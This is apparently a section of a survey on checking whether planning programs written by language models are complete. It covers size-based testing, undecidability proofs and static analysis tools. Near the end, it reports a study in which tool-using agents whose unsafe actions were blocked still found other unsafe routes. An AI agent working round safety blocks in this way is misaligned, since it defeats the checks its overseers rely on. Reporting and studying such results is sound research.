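Even a fault unrelated to size can cause failures more often in larger instances. Suppose each object independently has a 1% chance of starting in a condition the program can't handle. An instance with 10 objects has about a 10% chance of containing at least one object in that condition, and an instance with 100 has about a 63% chance. A failure rate measured on small instances would then greatly underestimate the rate on large ones.

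### Measuring coverage size by size

One improvement is to test every size separately and plot coverage against size. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, call this scaling-behaviour evaluation. They define size as the number of objects. At each size, the procedure works like this:

1. Find the combinations of generator settings that give an instance of this size, and pick one at random.
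2. Generate the instance, run the program on it, and record whether it succeeds.
3. Repeat until the confidence interval for coverage is narrow enough.
4. Move to the next size, and stop when coverage has been below a threshold for several sizes in a row.

Generators don't usually accept a total number of objects, so the first step must find parameters that produce n objects. In Childsnack, each child adds three objects, each tray and sandwich adds one, and there are always three tables. The procedure therefore looks for whole numbers that satisfy n = 3 × children + trays + sandwiches + 3, with at least as many sandwiches as children.

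Gros, Müller and colleagues applied this to neural networks that choose one action at a time. On the competition's Blocksworld instances, which have large gaps between sizes, average coverage at each size was mostly 0% or 100%. The new curve for the same network declined gradually. Using a fixed set of instances can also lead to a poor choice between candidates. When the researchers chose a Blocksworld network by its coverage on a fixed set, it performed well on instances with up to 24 objects. When they used progressively larger instances to choose a network from the same training run, it performed well with up to 59.

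#### Statistical model checking

This kind of measurement is called statistical model checking. It involves running a system many times on random inputs, estimating how often a property holds, and attaching a confidence interval to the estimate. Unlike ordinary model checking, which covers every possible behaviour of a model, it only samples those behaviours.

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues) presents a Python tool for statistical model checking. The tool only needs to start a run and apply actions, so it can test neural networks, conventional planners and planning programs in the same way. Users can set the precision and let the tool choose the number of runs, or set the number of runs and see how precise the result is.

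For a program that never fails in testing, the choice of interval matters a great deal. A common choice is the normal interval

X ± z·s/√k

where X is the observed coverage, k the number of runs, s the standard deviation of the results, and z about 1.96 for 95% confidence. If all 150 runs succeed, the results don't vary, so s is zero and the interval is exactly 100% to 100%. Taken literally, 150 tests would then prove that the program never fails on this distribution, while the calculation in the previous subsection still allows a failure rate of 2%. A rule that stops once this interval is narrow enough has the same defect, since a few successes in a row can end the test almost immediately unless there is a minimum number of runs.

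Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues point out that such intervals achieve their stated confidence only on average or in the limit. Their tool also offers methods they call sound, whose intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence, whatever that value is. These methods generally need more runs, but they are the better choice for a program that has passed every test.

A curve of coverage against instance size is far more informative than a single average, but it covers only the sizes tested. Perfect results on instances with up to 100 objects give no statistical bound for instances with 101. Extending the curve requires assuming that the program behaves the same way at larger sizes, and the best support for that assumption comes from reading the program's loops.

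### The Satellite experiment

Testing by size still leaves out unusual instances that the generator never produces. *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model rewrite the generator. The user states a condition in first-order logic, and the model modifies the existing generator so that every instance satisfies it. Z3, an automated theorem prover, checks each instance. If an instance violates the condition, Z3 returns a set of conflicting facts and requirements, which the model uses to revise its code. The same checks run again during the evaluation and discard any instance that fails them, so a bug in the generator can't introduce instances that violate the condition.

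In the Satellite domain, satellites turn towards targets and take images with their instruments. A satellite can power only one instrument at a time and must calibrate it before use. The standard generator always starts with power available on every satellite. The researchers asked for instances in which at least one satellite already has an instrument on. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano took three rounds and six minutes to produce a generator with no detected bugs.

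One experiment compared a program from the pipeline of Stein, Hodel and colleagues with a neural network and a conventional planner called LAMA. The problem instances had from 10 to 100 objects, in steps of two, with 150 runs per size. Each plan could have at most 120 actions, and the program had 45 seconds per instance.

| Method | Standard generator | An instrument already on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning program | struggled above 50 objects | 40% to 80% |
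| Neural network | scaled well | nearly 100% |
| LAMA | scaled well | nearly 100% |

The cause is that the plan doesn't switch off the instrument already running. Switching on an instrument requires available power, and the satellite has none while another is running, so switching on the second is an inapplicable action.

Stein, Hodel and colleagues had already described this fault in their written analysis of a Satellite program. They noted that it depends on which instrument the program uses first, which depends on the order in which Python goes through an unordered set. The same program might therefore solve an instance on one run and fail it on the next. They had found the fault by reading the code, without any suitable test, and the experiment then measured how often it mattered.

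The experiment doesn't refute the earlier judgement that a Satellite program was perfect, because that judgement covered only instances from the standard generator, where power is always available. The two programs may also be different, since Müller and colleagues don't identify theirs as the one that passed the earlier tests, and the pipeline produced both good and bad programs for this domain.

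The limits may explain some of the failures on problems with more than 50 objects. The analysed program switches each instrument off after use, so an image can take about six actions: switch on, turn, calibrate, turn, take the image, switch off. At that rate, 21 images need 126 actions, and a correct plan of that length would count as a failure. A plan that leaves instruments on between images can be much shorter.

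The 40% to 80% figure is also an unreliable estimate for the intended kind of instance. For every image in the goal, the modified generator added a satellite with a suitable instrument that calibrates in the same direction as the image. The condition didn't require this, and it made the instances easier. Z3 could confirm that each instance satisfied the condition, but checking instances individually can't show that a generator has left out most of the possibilities.

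#### Better generators

A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, tries to correct this. Its language model writes whole generators, and the pipeline also checks every instance for legality. The pipeline measures how much instances of the same size differ, for example in how many atoms of each kind they have, and gives these statistics to the model, which could otherwise avoid bugs by returning the same correct instance every time. With ten minutes for each generator, the pipeline produced two for each of ten domains, for about $4 in total. All the test instances from the selected generators passed the checks.

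The researchers repeated the Satellite test with an instrument already on in every satellite, using 50 instances at each of ten sizes and a one-minute limit. The program solved 80% to 100% of ordinary instances, but its coverage again dropped sharply on the special ones, while the neural network stayed near 100%. Because the fault also appeared with a different generator, the first result is unlikely to have come from how the model had narrowed the instances.

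These generators also miss some cases. The one for Floortile, where robots paint a grid, creates only single-robot instances, so its tests would not catch a program that makes two robots collide.

### When small tests are enough

Despite these limits, testing is the easiest way to find most faults. When Silver and colleagues removed the debugging loop, average coverage fell from 90% to 10% in Delivery and from 80% to 26% in Ferry. Two training tasks were usually enough to expose the errors that the loop repaired. Ordinary coding errors tend to show up quickly and in small instances. A program could work for up to fifty locations and fail beyond that, but a model is unlikely to write such a program. A perfect score therefore makes completeness considerably more plausible but can't prove it.

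Targeted tests can also be reassuring. Müller and colleagues tested the planning programs on Blocksworld instances in which all blocks start on the table and must form a single tower, and on Transport instances with one package to deliver over a short distance. The programs solved them all, and the Blocksworld plans were as short as possible.

Testing can give certainty for small sizes by covering every instance. Six blocks can form 4,051 different arrangements of towers, which gives about 16.4 million pairs of an initial arrangement and a complete goal arrangement. At a thousand instances per second, testing them all takes about four and a half hours, while testing every eight-block instance takes about five years. Treating instances that differ only in the names of the blocks as equivalent would reduce the work a lot, but this is safe only if the program ignores names and the order of its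 input.

#### Cutoffs

Exhaustive testing of small instances would prove completeness if there were a proven cutoff, which is a size c such that a program that solves every valid instance up to size c also solves all larger ones.

For a simple program, finding a cutoff can be easy. The Ferry program printed by Silver and colleagues handles one car at a time. It sails the ferry to the car if the ferry is elsewhere, boards the car, sails to the car's destination if necessary, and unloads it. Only the ferry's position carries over from one car to the next, and the ferry is always empty in between. This assumes that the object names follow the expected pattern, the ferry starts empty, and every car starts at a location and has a destination.

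In the ferry program, each car's part of the plan depends only on the ferry's location, the car's location, and the car's destination. These can be three different places, all the same place, or two the same and one different, which can happen in three ways, so there are five cases. If the program handles all five with a single car, it handles any number of cars, because moving one car never disturbs another. One car and three locations are therefore a cutoff for this program, and passing the five tests completes the proof.

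The guarantee here depends mostly on the argument that the cars don't affect each other, which comes from the program's text and the domain's rules. The five tests add very little to it. They would prove nothing about a program that, for example, behaved differently after its tenth car.

Every program trivially has a cutoff. If the program is complete, any number will do, and if it isn't, the size of its smallest failing instance will. The difficulty is knowing which number it is. Stein, Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on guarantees by Hu and Levesque (2010), which showed that logical reasoning can automatically find complete programs for a restricted class called one-dimensional planning problems. Python programs written by language models are not restricted in this way, and no procedure can compute a correct cutoff for all of them.

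## Why no procedure can decide every case

No tool can correctly report, for every planning program and its domain and validity constraints, whether the program is complete. This holds even if the tool only has to handle programs that always finish quickly.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. It is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Authors usually credit this result to Alan Turing, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many such statements and examines their accuracy.

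The usual proof is short. Suppose a procedure halts(p, x) always reported correctly whether program p stops on input x. Someone could then write this program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` reports that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` reports that it will loop forever. Either report would be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

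Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide such a property for all programs. Completeness is such a property, because it depends only on which plans the program returns, and a domain like Spanner has both complete and incomplete programs. So no procedure can decide completeness for all Python programs.

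The standard proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever. For Spanner, it would put an arbitrary computation in front of a correct Spanner program, so that the combined program is complete if and only if the computation stops. This proof doesn't cover programs that always terminate, such as those written in Lean, but completeness is undecidable for them too, and a very small domain is enough to prove it.

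### A planning program with a Turing machine inside

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. A head moves along a tape of symbols, one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes and where it moves next. Turing machines can carry out any computation that a Python program can. The halting problem is undecidable for them even when the tape starts blank.

The domain has one predicate, `done`, and one action, `finish`, which has no preconditions and makes `done` true. A valid instance has n objects, where n is any whole number from 0 up. The objects have no properties and only make the instance larger. In every instance, `done` starts false and the goal is to make it true. The plan [finish] solves every instance, and the empty plan solves none.

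Choose a Turing machine M and write its rules into the following program:

```
solve(instance):
    n = number of objects in the instance
    simulate M on a blank tape for n steps, or until it halts
    if M has halted: return []
    otherwise: return [finish]
```

The program always terminates, because it simulates at most n steps, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to n. Its plan is always executable, since the empty plan contains no actions and `finish` has no preconditions. The program can therefore fail only if its plan misses the goal.

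If M never halts, it has not halted after n steps for any n, so the program returns [finish] for every instance and is complete.

If M halts, it halts at some step k. The program then returns the correct plan for every instance with fewer than k objects and the empty plan for every instance with k or more. The empty plan leaves `done` false, so the program is incomplete.

The program is therefore complete exactly when M never halts. With a procedure for deciding completeness, we could decide whether any machine halts by writing its rules into the program and applying the procedure. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such procedure exists.

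The domain is very easy, so the difficulty comes entirely from the program. For example, M could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. The program is then complete if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving completeness would also prove the conjecture.

### Consequences for testing and proof

Requiring programs to terminate or run fast does not make completeness decidable. Lean would accept this program because its loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Its completeness can also be stated in Lean, but no procedure can decide all statements of this form.

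#### No computable test size

The same program shows why no procedure can compute a correct cutoff for every planning program. Given such a procedure, we could compute a cutoff c for the program containing M, then test the program on the instances with 0 to c objects. This takes finitely many tests, because there is only one instance of each size, apart from the names of the objects. If the program passes them all, it is complete and M never halts, and if it fails one, M halts. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Letting it overestimate would not help, because any number above a correct cutoff is also a correct cutoff.

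Even very short programs can need enormous cutoffs. One Turing machine with five states and two symbols has only ten entries in its rule table, but it runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before it halts. The planning program containing it returns a correct plan for every instance with fewer than 47,176,870 objects and fails on all the others. Confidence bounds from random tests do not rule out this kind of failure.

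#### Incomplete programs can be exposed

Showing that a program is incomplete is easier than showing that it is complete. A computer can generate the valid instances in order of size, run the program on each, and validate the plans. If the program always terminates and is incomplete, this search eventually reaches an instance on which the program fails. If the program is complete, the search runs forever and never confirms completeness.

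The search requires a test for whether an instance is valid, and constraints written in Lean may not provide one. The search also works less well for programs that might not terminate, because no general method can distinguish an endless run from a slow one.

#### Some complete programs have no proof

A search through all possible proofs could run alongside the search for a failing instance. A computer can list every possible text in order of length, and a proof assistant can check whether each one is a valid proof that the program is complete. Suppose the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and every complete program has a proof. Then for any program that always terminates, one of the two searches would succeed, so together they would decide completeness. Since no procedure can do that, every fixed sound proof system leaves some complete programs without a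 proof. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

We can describe such a program explicitly. Let M search through all proofs that use Lean's standard axioms and halt if it finds one that derives a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, M never halts and the planning program is complete, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no proof from those axioms can show that it is complete. Stronger axioms could settle the question for this program, but other complete programs would still have no proof from them.

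### Finite sets of instances

These results hold only when there are infinitely many instances. In *A review of generalized planning*, Jiménez, Segovia-Aguas and Jonsson (2019) formally define the task for a finite set of instances but note that the set can also be infinite. If the set is finite and the program always terminates, testing it on every instance shows whether it solves them all.

The finite case is decidable even for some programs that may loop forever. Segovia Aguas (2018), in *Program Synthesis for Generalized Planning*, a thesis that draws on joint work with Jiménez and Jonsson, studies programs in which each line is an action, a conditional jump or an end instruction. These programs have no variables of their own. What happens next depends only on which atoms are true and which line is current, so with f possible atoms and r lines there are at most

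2^f × r

different situations. A program that has executed more instructions than this must have been in the same situation twice, and it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker can therefore count the instructions and report an endless loop once the count passes the limit. With 20 atoms and four lines, the limit is about 4.2 million. With 100 atoms, it is about 5 × 10³⁰.

The counter takes up little memory, but reaching the limit can take far too long. Segovia Aguas proves that checking such a program on a single instance is PSPACE-complete. This means that an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input is enough, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with that much memory. His proof also puts a Turing machine into a planning problem, but one whose tape has a fixed length. Atoms record the machine's state, the position of its head and the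 symbols on the tape, and an action called `simulate` carries out one step. The program is:

```
0. simulate
1. if "accept" is false, go to line 0
2. end
```

The program solves the instance if and only if the machine accepts its input. Whether the machine accepts is decidable because its tape has a fixed length, unlike the unlimited tape of the machine M above, so it has only finitely many configurations.

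Actual checks can be much faster than this worst case. Segovia Aguas checked four short programs, including one that reverses a list, on instances larger than those used to create them. With the faster of two planners, each check took less than two seconds.

But a program that is correct on a finite set of instances may fail on others. In another of his experiments, a planner used three input instances to generate programs for counting how often an element occurs in a list. A four-line program solved 27 of 40 further instances and ran out of time on the rest. An eight-line program also solved the three input instances, but only three of the 40 further ones.

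A related question is whether any program solves every problem in a finite set. *Generalized Planning* (Hu and De Giacomo, 2011) proves that this is always decidable. The method combines the problems into one planning problem and works on all of them side by side. It tracks which problems have produced the same observations so far, because a program cannot distinguish between these and must choose the same action for each. The combined problem has finitely many states, so a search can settle the question. The question is PSPACE-complete if the input lists every state individually, and EXPSPACE-complete for compact descriptions such as PDDL, where the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the description.

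### What the theorem does not show

Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program may still be easy to analyse. Five cases and a short argument were enough for the Ferry program in the previous section. Most planning programs written by language models are similar loops over the goals, and a task such as delivering packages does not require simulating a Turing machine.

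A failed search for a proof is also weak evidence that no proof exists. Stein and colleagues have no proof for their Transport program, but they point out that this shows only that the language model could not produce one, not that the program is incomplete. Nothing suggests that this program is among those for which no proof exists.

### Three ways round undecidability

#### Restricting the programs

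A checking procedure can always give the right answer if it handles only a limited class of programs. Fang and colleagues translate planning programs into a logic that is undecidable in general, then define a class of simple integer programs for which verification is decidable.

A restriction can also make a cutoff computable. Hu and De Giacomo show this for a simplified version of one-dimensional planning problems, in which a program has to process some unknown number of similar items one at a time. Apart from the number of items left, a state consists of m yes-or-no properties, and the program can observe whether any items are left but not how many. If the program has l internal states and solves the problems with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N items, where

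N = l × 2^m + 1,

then it solves the problem for any number of items. A program with five internal states, in a domain with three such properties, therefore needs 42 tests, with 0 to 41 items.

The bound works because there are only l × 2^m combinations of an internal state and property values. With more items than that, some combination must occur at two different item counts. Until the items run out, the program behaves the same way each time it returns to that combination, so a larger problem only adds rounds of a loop that the tests already covered. The program containing M falls outside this class because it can count the objects and store a tape that keeps growing, which gives it unlimited internal states.

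#### Allowing the answer "unknown"

A tool can accept any program as input if it may answer "unknown" as well as "complete" or "incomplete". Whenever it answers "complete" or "incomplete", it must be correct. A tool that always answers "unknown" meets this requirement but is useless, so a tool's value depends on how often it reaches a verdict on the programs people actually write.

Improving the tool can resolve some unknown cases, but infinitely many will always remain. If only finitely many remained, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would give a complete decision procedure, which cannot exist.

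#### Looking for a proof case by case

A person or a language model can also try to prove that one particular program is complete. The search may fail, but checking a finished proof is finite and mechanical. Stein and colleagues had a language model search for completeness proofs, and it found them for programs in 12 of 13 domains. Lean handles termination in a similar way. It recognises some common kinds of terminating function automatically, and for others the programmer has to supply an argument.

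Another advantage of this approach is that a user needs only one complete program for a domain. If a program is hard to prove complete, the user can replace it with one that is easier to reason about. For example, in the domain whose only action is `finish`, a program that always returns [finish] is complete, and the proof takes only a line or two.

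## What automatic analysis of the code can establish

Many tools automatically look for faults in Python code, from parsers, which check grammar, to model checkers, which analyze huge numbers of inputs at once. No tool can decide completeness for every program, so each one checks a narrower property, such as whether the program can crash. How much these checks help depends on which faults planning programs have.

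### The faults in planning programs

Stein, Hodel and colleagues classified the errors that remained in their programs after debugging. The table covers the runs whose program failed on at least one test instance.

| Model | Python exception | Timeout | Inapplicable action | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 14% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18% | 15% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 13% | 15% | 35% | 32% |
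| Qwen3 Thinking | 13% | 12% | 51% | 24% |

The paper defines each figure as the share of failing runs in which that error occurred at least once. A run can have several kinds of error, so the rows don't have to add up to 100%, though most come close.

Exceptions and timeouts leave the user without a plan, so they count as termination failures. Inapplicable actions count as executability failures. The last two columns total 64–75% for each model, so most recorded errors are in plans that the program returned.

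### Missed faults and false alarms

An analysis tool can miss a fault, or it can raise a false alarm about code that works. Missed faults matter more for a guarantee, because the user relies on a clean report. A tool is called sound for a kind of fault if it never misses one. By Rice's theorem, a tool that always returns yes or no must make at least one of these mistakes on some programs.

Many practical tools both miss errors and raise false alarms. *A View from the Bridge* (2026) presents XTYPECHECK, which looks for type errors where Python or JavaScript calls code written in another language. On a small JavaScript benchmark, it found 28 of 30 known errors and raised seven false alarms.

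### Parsers, linters and type checkers

A parser checks that the code is grammatical Python, with no missing brackets or colons. Python parses a file before running it, so the first test run finds these errors anyway. A linter looks for suspicious patterns, such as a name that the program never defines.

Neither checks the contents of text strings, and the Python planning programs return their actions as strings. A program can therefore be grammatical Python and still produce a useless plan, for example by outputting "(stack b1) b2)", which has a stray bracket.

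A type checker works out what kind of value each expression has and whether each operation suits it. It relies partly on annotations, like those in the first line of the programs that Stein, Hodel and colleagues published:

```
def generate_solution(objects: Set[str], init: Set[Tuple],
                      goal: Set[Tuple]) -> List[str]:
```

The function takes a set of strings and two sets of tuples (fixed sequences of values), with one tuple per atom, and returns a list of strings. Type checkers such as mypy and Pyright can prevent some exceptions by reporting a path through the function that returns nothing, or an attempt to add a number to a string.

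*An Enumerative Embedding of the Python Type System in ACL2s* (2025) notes that Python's type checkers both miss faults and raise false alarms. Its example is a function with a floating-point bug that mypy and another checker, pytype, both missed. In a simpler example from Posit (2026), a function turns its input into a string, and a line after the function adds 1 to the result. That line always crashes. Three checkers flag it, but a newer one, ty, does not.

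Type checkers can raise false alarms. bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* describes a nine-line program that runs without errors. The program takes a function that picks one of two values at random, and it fixes the first value as None before supplying 2 as the second. Five type checkers, including mypy, Pyright and ty, rejected the program because they inferred that the second value also had to be None.

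The tools are still changing quickly. Version 2.3 of mypy came out in July 2026. In a comparison by the developers of Pyrefly, a competing checker, mypy passed 74.8% of the official tests of Python's typing rules, Pyright passed 93.4% and Pyrefly passed 96.9%. These figures measure how closely a tool follows the typing rules, not how many bugs it finds.

#### A well-typed program that crashes

One of the programs that Stein, Hodel and colleagues debugged was for Logistics, the domain with trucks and aeroplanes. It kept a set of the atoms that were currently true, and updated the set when a truck moved:

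```
current_state.remove(('at', truck, current_loc))
```

On one debugging task, this line raised a KeyError, the exception Python uses when a program tries to remove something that isn't in a set. The program tried to remove at(t0, l0-0), but according to its record, truck t0 was not at that location.

The types are correct, because `current_state` is a set of tuples and the program removes a tuple. But the types don't record whether the set contains that tuple, which depends on the instance and on everything the program has done so far.

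Python also has a `discard` method, which does nothing if the item is missing. Using it here would prevent the exception, but the program would still have the wrong location for the truck. It might then return a plan that drives the truck from a place where it isn't. That fault would be counted in the inapplicable actions column instead of the exceptions column, so a lower rate of exceptions doesn't necessarily mean better programs.

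### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Interval analysis describes each number by a range. If x is between 0 and 5, then x + 1 is between 1 and 6. The ranges can be wider than necessary, but they contain every value that can occur.

If a loop counter starts at 0 and grows by one on each pass, its range is 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on without end. After a few rounds, the analysis replaces the upper limit with infinity, a step called widening, so that the result holds for any number of passes.

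DeepSeek's Blocksworld program contains a loop that suits this method. It builds each goal tower from a list called `stack`, which starts with the bottom block:

```
for i in range(1, len(stack)):
    pick up stack[i]
    stack it on stack[i-1]
```

The program would crash if `i` were ever past the end of the list `stack`. Simple interval analysis finds only that `i` is at least 1 and that the list has at least one block, so it raises a false alarm. A more precise analysis that also tracks relations between variables finds that `i` is at most `len(stack) − 1`, which proves that both list accesses are safe for towers of any height.

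But this only shows that the loop never reads past the end of the list, and the analysis would give the same result if the program stacked the blocks in the wrong order.

Few such tools exist for Python. One is MOPSA, a public analyser that uses abstract interpretation to look for runtime errors. According to *A View from the Bridge*, it is the only public tool for Python that applies to the kind of mixed-language code XTYPECHECK handles, and it needs a handwritten driver for each extension.

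### Termination provers

A termination prover looks for a ranking function, which maps the program's variables to a whole number that never goes below zero and gets smaller on every pass of a loop. If one exists, the loop must end.

The first phase of the same Blocksworld program, which takes all the towers apart, is roughly:

```
while some block is not on the table:
    if the hand holds a block: put it down
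    otherwise:
        find a clear block that is not on the table
        if there is none: leave the loop
        lift it and delete its entry from current_on
```

The dictionary `current_on` records which block each block rests on. Let k be its number of entries, and let h be 1 if the hand holds a block and 0 otherwise. A suitable ranking function is

2k + h

Lifting a block removes one entry and fills the hand, so the value goes from 2k to 2(k − 1) + 1 = 2k − 1. Putting a block down empties the hand, so the value goes from 2k + 1 to 2k. Every pass lowers the value by one, so the loop ends on every input, including invalid instances such as circular towers.

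Another loop in the program follows each goal tower upwards until it reaches the top. It ends because it can never visit the same block twice. To prove this, a tool has to infer that the program's dictionaries give each block at most one block below it, and that the starting block has none. These facts are much harder to find automatically than a decreasing counter.

Some loops terminate only on valid instances. In Hiking, a walker crosses a grid along a marked trail, and GPT-4o's program follows the trail until the current location equals the target. A proof that this loop ends must assume that the trail leads to the target. Endless loops occurred in this domain. In one run with Qwen3, most of the 20 programs were still running when the 45-second limit stopped them.

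A termination proof rules out only some of the failures in the timeout column, since a program that finishes after an hour also times out. Established termination provers are mostly for languages such as C and Java, so a user would first have to translate the Python program and make sure that the translation behaves the same way.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on placeholders that stand for many possible inputs. CrossHair, an open-source tool for Python, calls the function with objects that behave like ordinary numbers or strings but contain formulas. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, when execution reaches a line such as `if x > 0`, the tool uses the theorem prover Z3 to check whether the condition could still turn out either true or false. If so, it picks one outcome at random, adds that choice to the constraints on x, and continues. Later runs make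 different choices and explore other paths.

If a path ends in an exception, Z3 finds a specific input that leads there. The user can also attach conditions for the tool to check, such as "the result is never negative". CrossHair's *The Details* explains that the trivial condition "True" is enough to make the tool look for exceptions.

A crash that CrossHair reports is usually real, because CrossHair executes the actual code, but it may happen only on invalid instances. The annotations of the Blocksworld program allow an initial state that contains an empty tuple, and the program crashes when it looks for the tuple's first item. It also crashes on an instance with one block b and only the atom clear(b), because it looks up what b rests on and finds no entry. Neither instance is valid, so these crashes don't count against completeness. To exclude such instances, the user has to write the validity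 constraints as preconditions in Python.

According to CrossHair's *Limitations*, finding no counterexample doesn't guarantee that the property holds. By default, the tool stops after five runs in a row without significant progress. Schanely (2026), in *crosshair-tool 0.0.112*, still classifies the October 2026 release as alpha software.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking considers all inputs and paths together, up to a limit of k passes through each loop. The tool replaces each loop with k copies of its body and translates the result into a formula whose solutions describe the inputs that cause a fault within k passes. A solver then searches for a solution. If none exists, no input causes a fault within that limit.

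ESBMC began as a checker for C in 2009 and has accepted Python since 2024. Its default limit is one pass through a loop, according to ESBMC's *Usage*, and users can raise it. If a program's loops never exceed a fixed number of passes, a high enough limit covers every run. Planning programs need more passes for larger instances, so no limit covers every instance. For example, a limit of ten would miss the fault in the Spanner program that stops after fifty locations.

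#### k-induction

A method called k-induction can remove the limit. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool, describes the method's two parts. The base case checks that the property being verified holds for the first k steps. The inductive step assumes that the property holds for any k states in a row and tries to prove it for the next one. If both succeed, the property holds for runs of any length.

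The inductive step often fails even though the property is true. Suppose a loop uses up one spanner for each nut, starting with at least as many spanners as nuts, and the property is that the number of spanners never drops below zero. The real program never reaches a state with one nut and no spanners, but the assumption allows it, and the next pass would bring the count to −1. A larger k doesn't help, because the assumption also allows a state with k nuts and k − 1 spanners, from which the count drops below zero on the kth pass.

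The solution is to add the invariant that there are always at least as many spanners as nuts. Each pass lowers both numbers by one, so the invariant stays true and the proof succeeds. ESBMC can get simple invariants from interval analysis, which raised the number of programs it could prove correct by up to 7%. A language model can also propose invariants. ESBMC checks each one before using it, so a wrong invariant can't produce a false proof.

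#### How much Python the tool supports

ESBMC can't yet analyse the published Blocksworld program unmodified. The program adds items to sets with `.add()` and uses `any()` to test whether some block is still off the table. According to its *Limitations*, ESBMC doesn't support `.add()` and accepts `any()` only for lists written out in full. It also doesn't support `deque`, which Python programmers often use for the kind of path search found in the Spanner and Transport programs.

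Partial support for a language feature can cause false alarms. ESBMC's *Supported Features* lists the KeyError that Python raises when a dictionary lacks a key. But if a program builds a dictionary with a comprehension, a common shorthand, ESBMC treats every later lookup as a KeyError.

Even the first example in ESBMC's usage guide depends on ESBMC treating type annotations differently from Python. The program annotates a random decimal number as an integer and divides by it. ESBMC converts the number to an integer, so a tiny positive value becomes zero, and it reports a division by zero. Python doesn't convert values to match annotations, so the original program runs without error on the reported values. The guide reproduces the crash only after adding explicit conversions.

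### Why the domain's rules are necessary

The table shows which faults each kind of tool deals with when it has only the Python code.

| Tool | What it checks | Can it miss such a fault? | Can it raise false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | grammar | no | no |
| Linter | suspicious patterns | yes | yes |
| Type checker | exceptions from wrong types | yes | yes |
| Abstract interpretation | exceptions | not if sound | yes |
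| Termination prover | endless loops | not if sound | may answer "unknown" |
| CrossHair | exceptions and stated conditions | yes | occasionally |
| ESBMC with a loop limit | exceptions and stated conditions | yes, beyond the limit | yes, where its model of Python is wrong |

None of them checks for inapplicable actions or missed goals, and better engineering wouldn't change this. If spanners in Spanner never wore out, so that tightening a nut didn't delete useable(s), a program that uses one spanner for every nut would be correct. The same program is wrong in the original domain. A tool that analyzes only the Python text has to give the same answer in both cases, so one answer will be wrong.

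A user could supply the missing rules by writing a small simulator in Python and analysing it together with the program:

```
assume the instance satisfies the validity constraints
state = the initial atoms
for action in solve(instance):
    assert all preconditions of action hold in state
    state = (state minus deleted atoms) plus added atoms
assert state satisfies the goal
```

An inapplicable action or a missed goal now violates an assertion, and CrossHair and ESBMC can search for such violations. If the number of objects is limited, this search is like testing every small instance, except that the solver can handle many of them at once. Proving that no assertion fails at any size would require invariants that relate the program's variables to the planning state, such as that the program's record of each truck's location is always correct.

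### Giving actions types

Types alone can rule out some bad plans. In the Lean programs of Stein, Jain and colleagues, a plan is a list of typed actions instead of strings. The action type has one constructor (a way to build a value) for each action schema, and each constructor takes a fixed number of arguments. For example, `walk` takes a start, a destination and a man. Lean rejects a program that builds a `walk` with two arguments or uses an action that isn't in the domain.

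Lean also requires functions that take an action as input to handle every constructor. If the function that applies effects omitted the case for tightening nuts, Lean would reject it. This check catches missing cases in the domain simulator, but it doesn't require the planning program to use every action.

| Fault in the program's output | Strings in Python | Typed actions in Lean |
|---|---|---|
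| an action that isn't in the domain | accepted | rejected |
| the wrong number of arguments | accepted | rejected |
| a nut in place of a location | accepted | accepted |
| a spanner that no longer works | accepted | accepted |
| a nut left loose at the end | accepted | accepted |

Lean accepts a nut in place of a location because this encoding represents every object as a natural number. The requirement that a number stand for a location is a precondition of `walk`, not part of its type. A Python program could go slightly further by using separate types for men, nuts, spanners and locations, so that a type checker could detect when the program confuses them.

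A spanner that no longer works is different, because its type stays the same while the state changes. The same spanner works on the first nut but not the second. The preconditions are therefore separate logical statements, and showing that they hold at every step requires a proof.

Typed actions might have prevented some of the inapplicable actions in the Python programs, but the published error figures don't show how many, because they don't separate malformed actions from well-formed ones with false preconditions.

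### Safety rules

Model checkers can also test whether a robot program written by a language model could ever break a safety rule, such as entering a closed area. The tool represents the program and its surroundings as a finite set of states with transitions between them, then searches for a path that breaks the rule. If no such path exists, the program cannot break the rule within this finite-state model.

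In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing such rules for AI agents. They express the rules in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events, for example that a user must log in before seeing any data. Executability fits this pattern, since it forbids any action whose preconditions are false. Reaching the goal is different because it requires something to happen. The program that always returns the empty plan never breaks a rule against forbidden actions. Temporal logic can also express that the goal must hold at the end, but the tool has to check this as an additional property.

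Blocking unsafe actions can leave most tasks unfinished. In one study in the review, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, partly because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of agents that choose actions as they go, so its figures are weak evidence about planning programs.

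A complete planning program can also be unsafe. In a long corridor, the Spanner strategy would break a rule against carrying more than five spanners at once. The domain file has no such limit, and a completeness proof would not reveal the problem.

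## Program classes and abstractions that can be checked automatically

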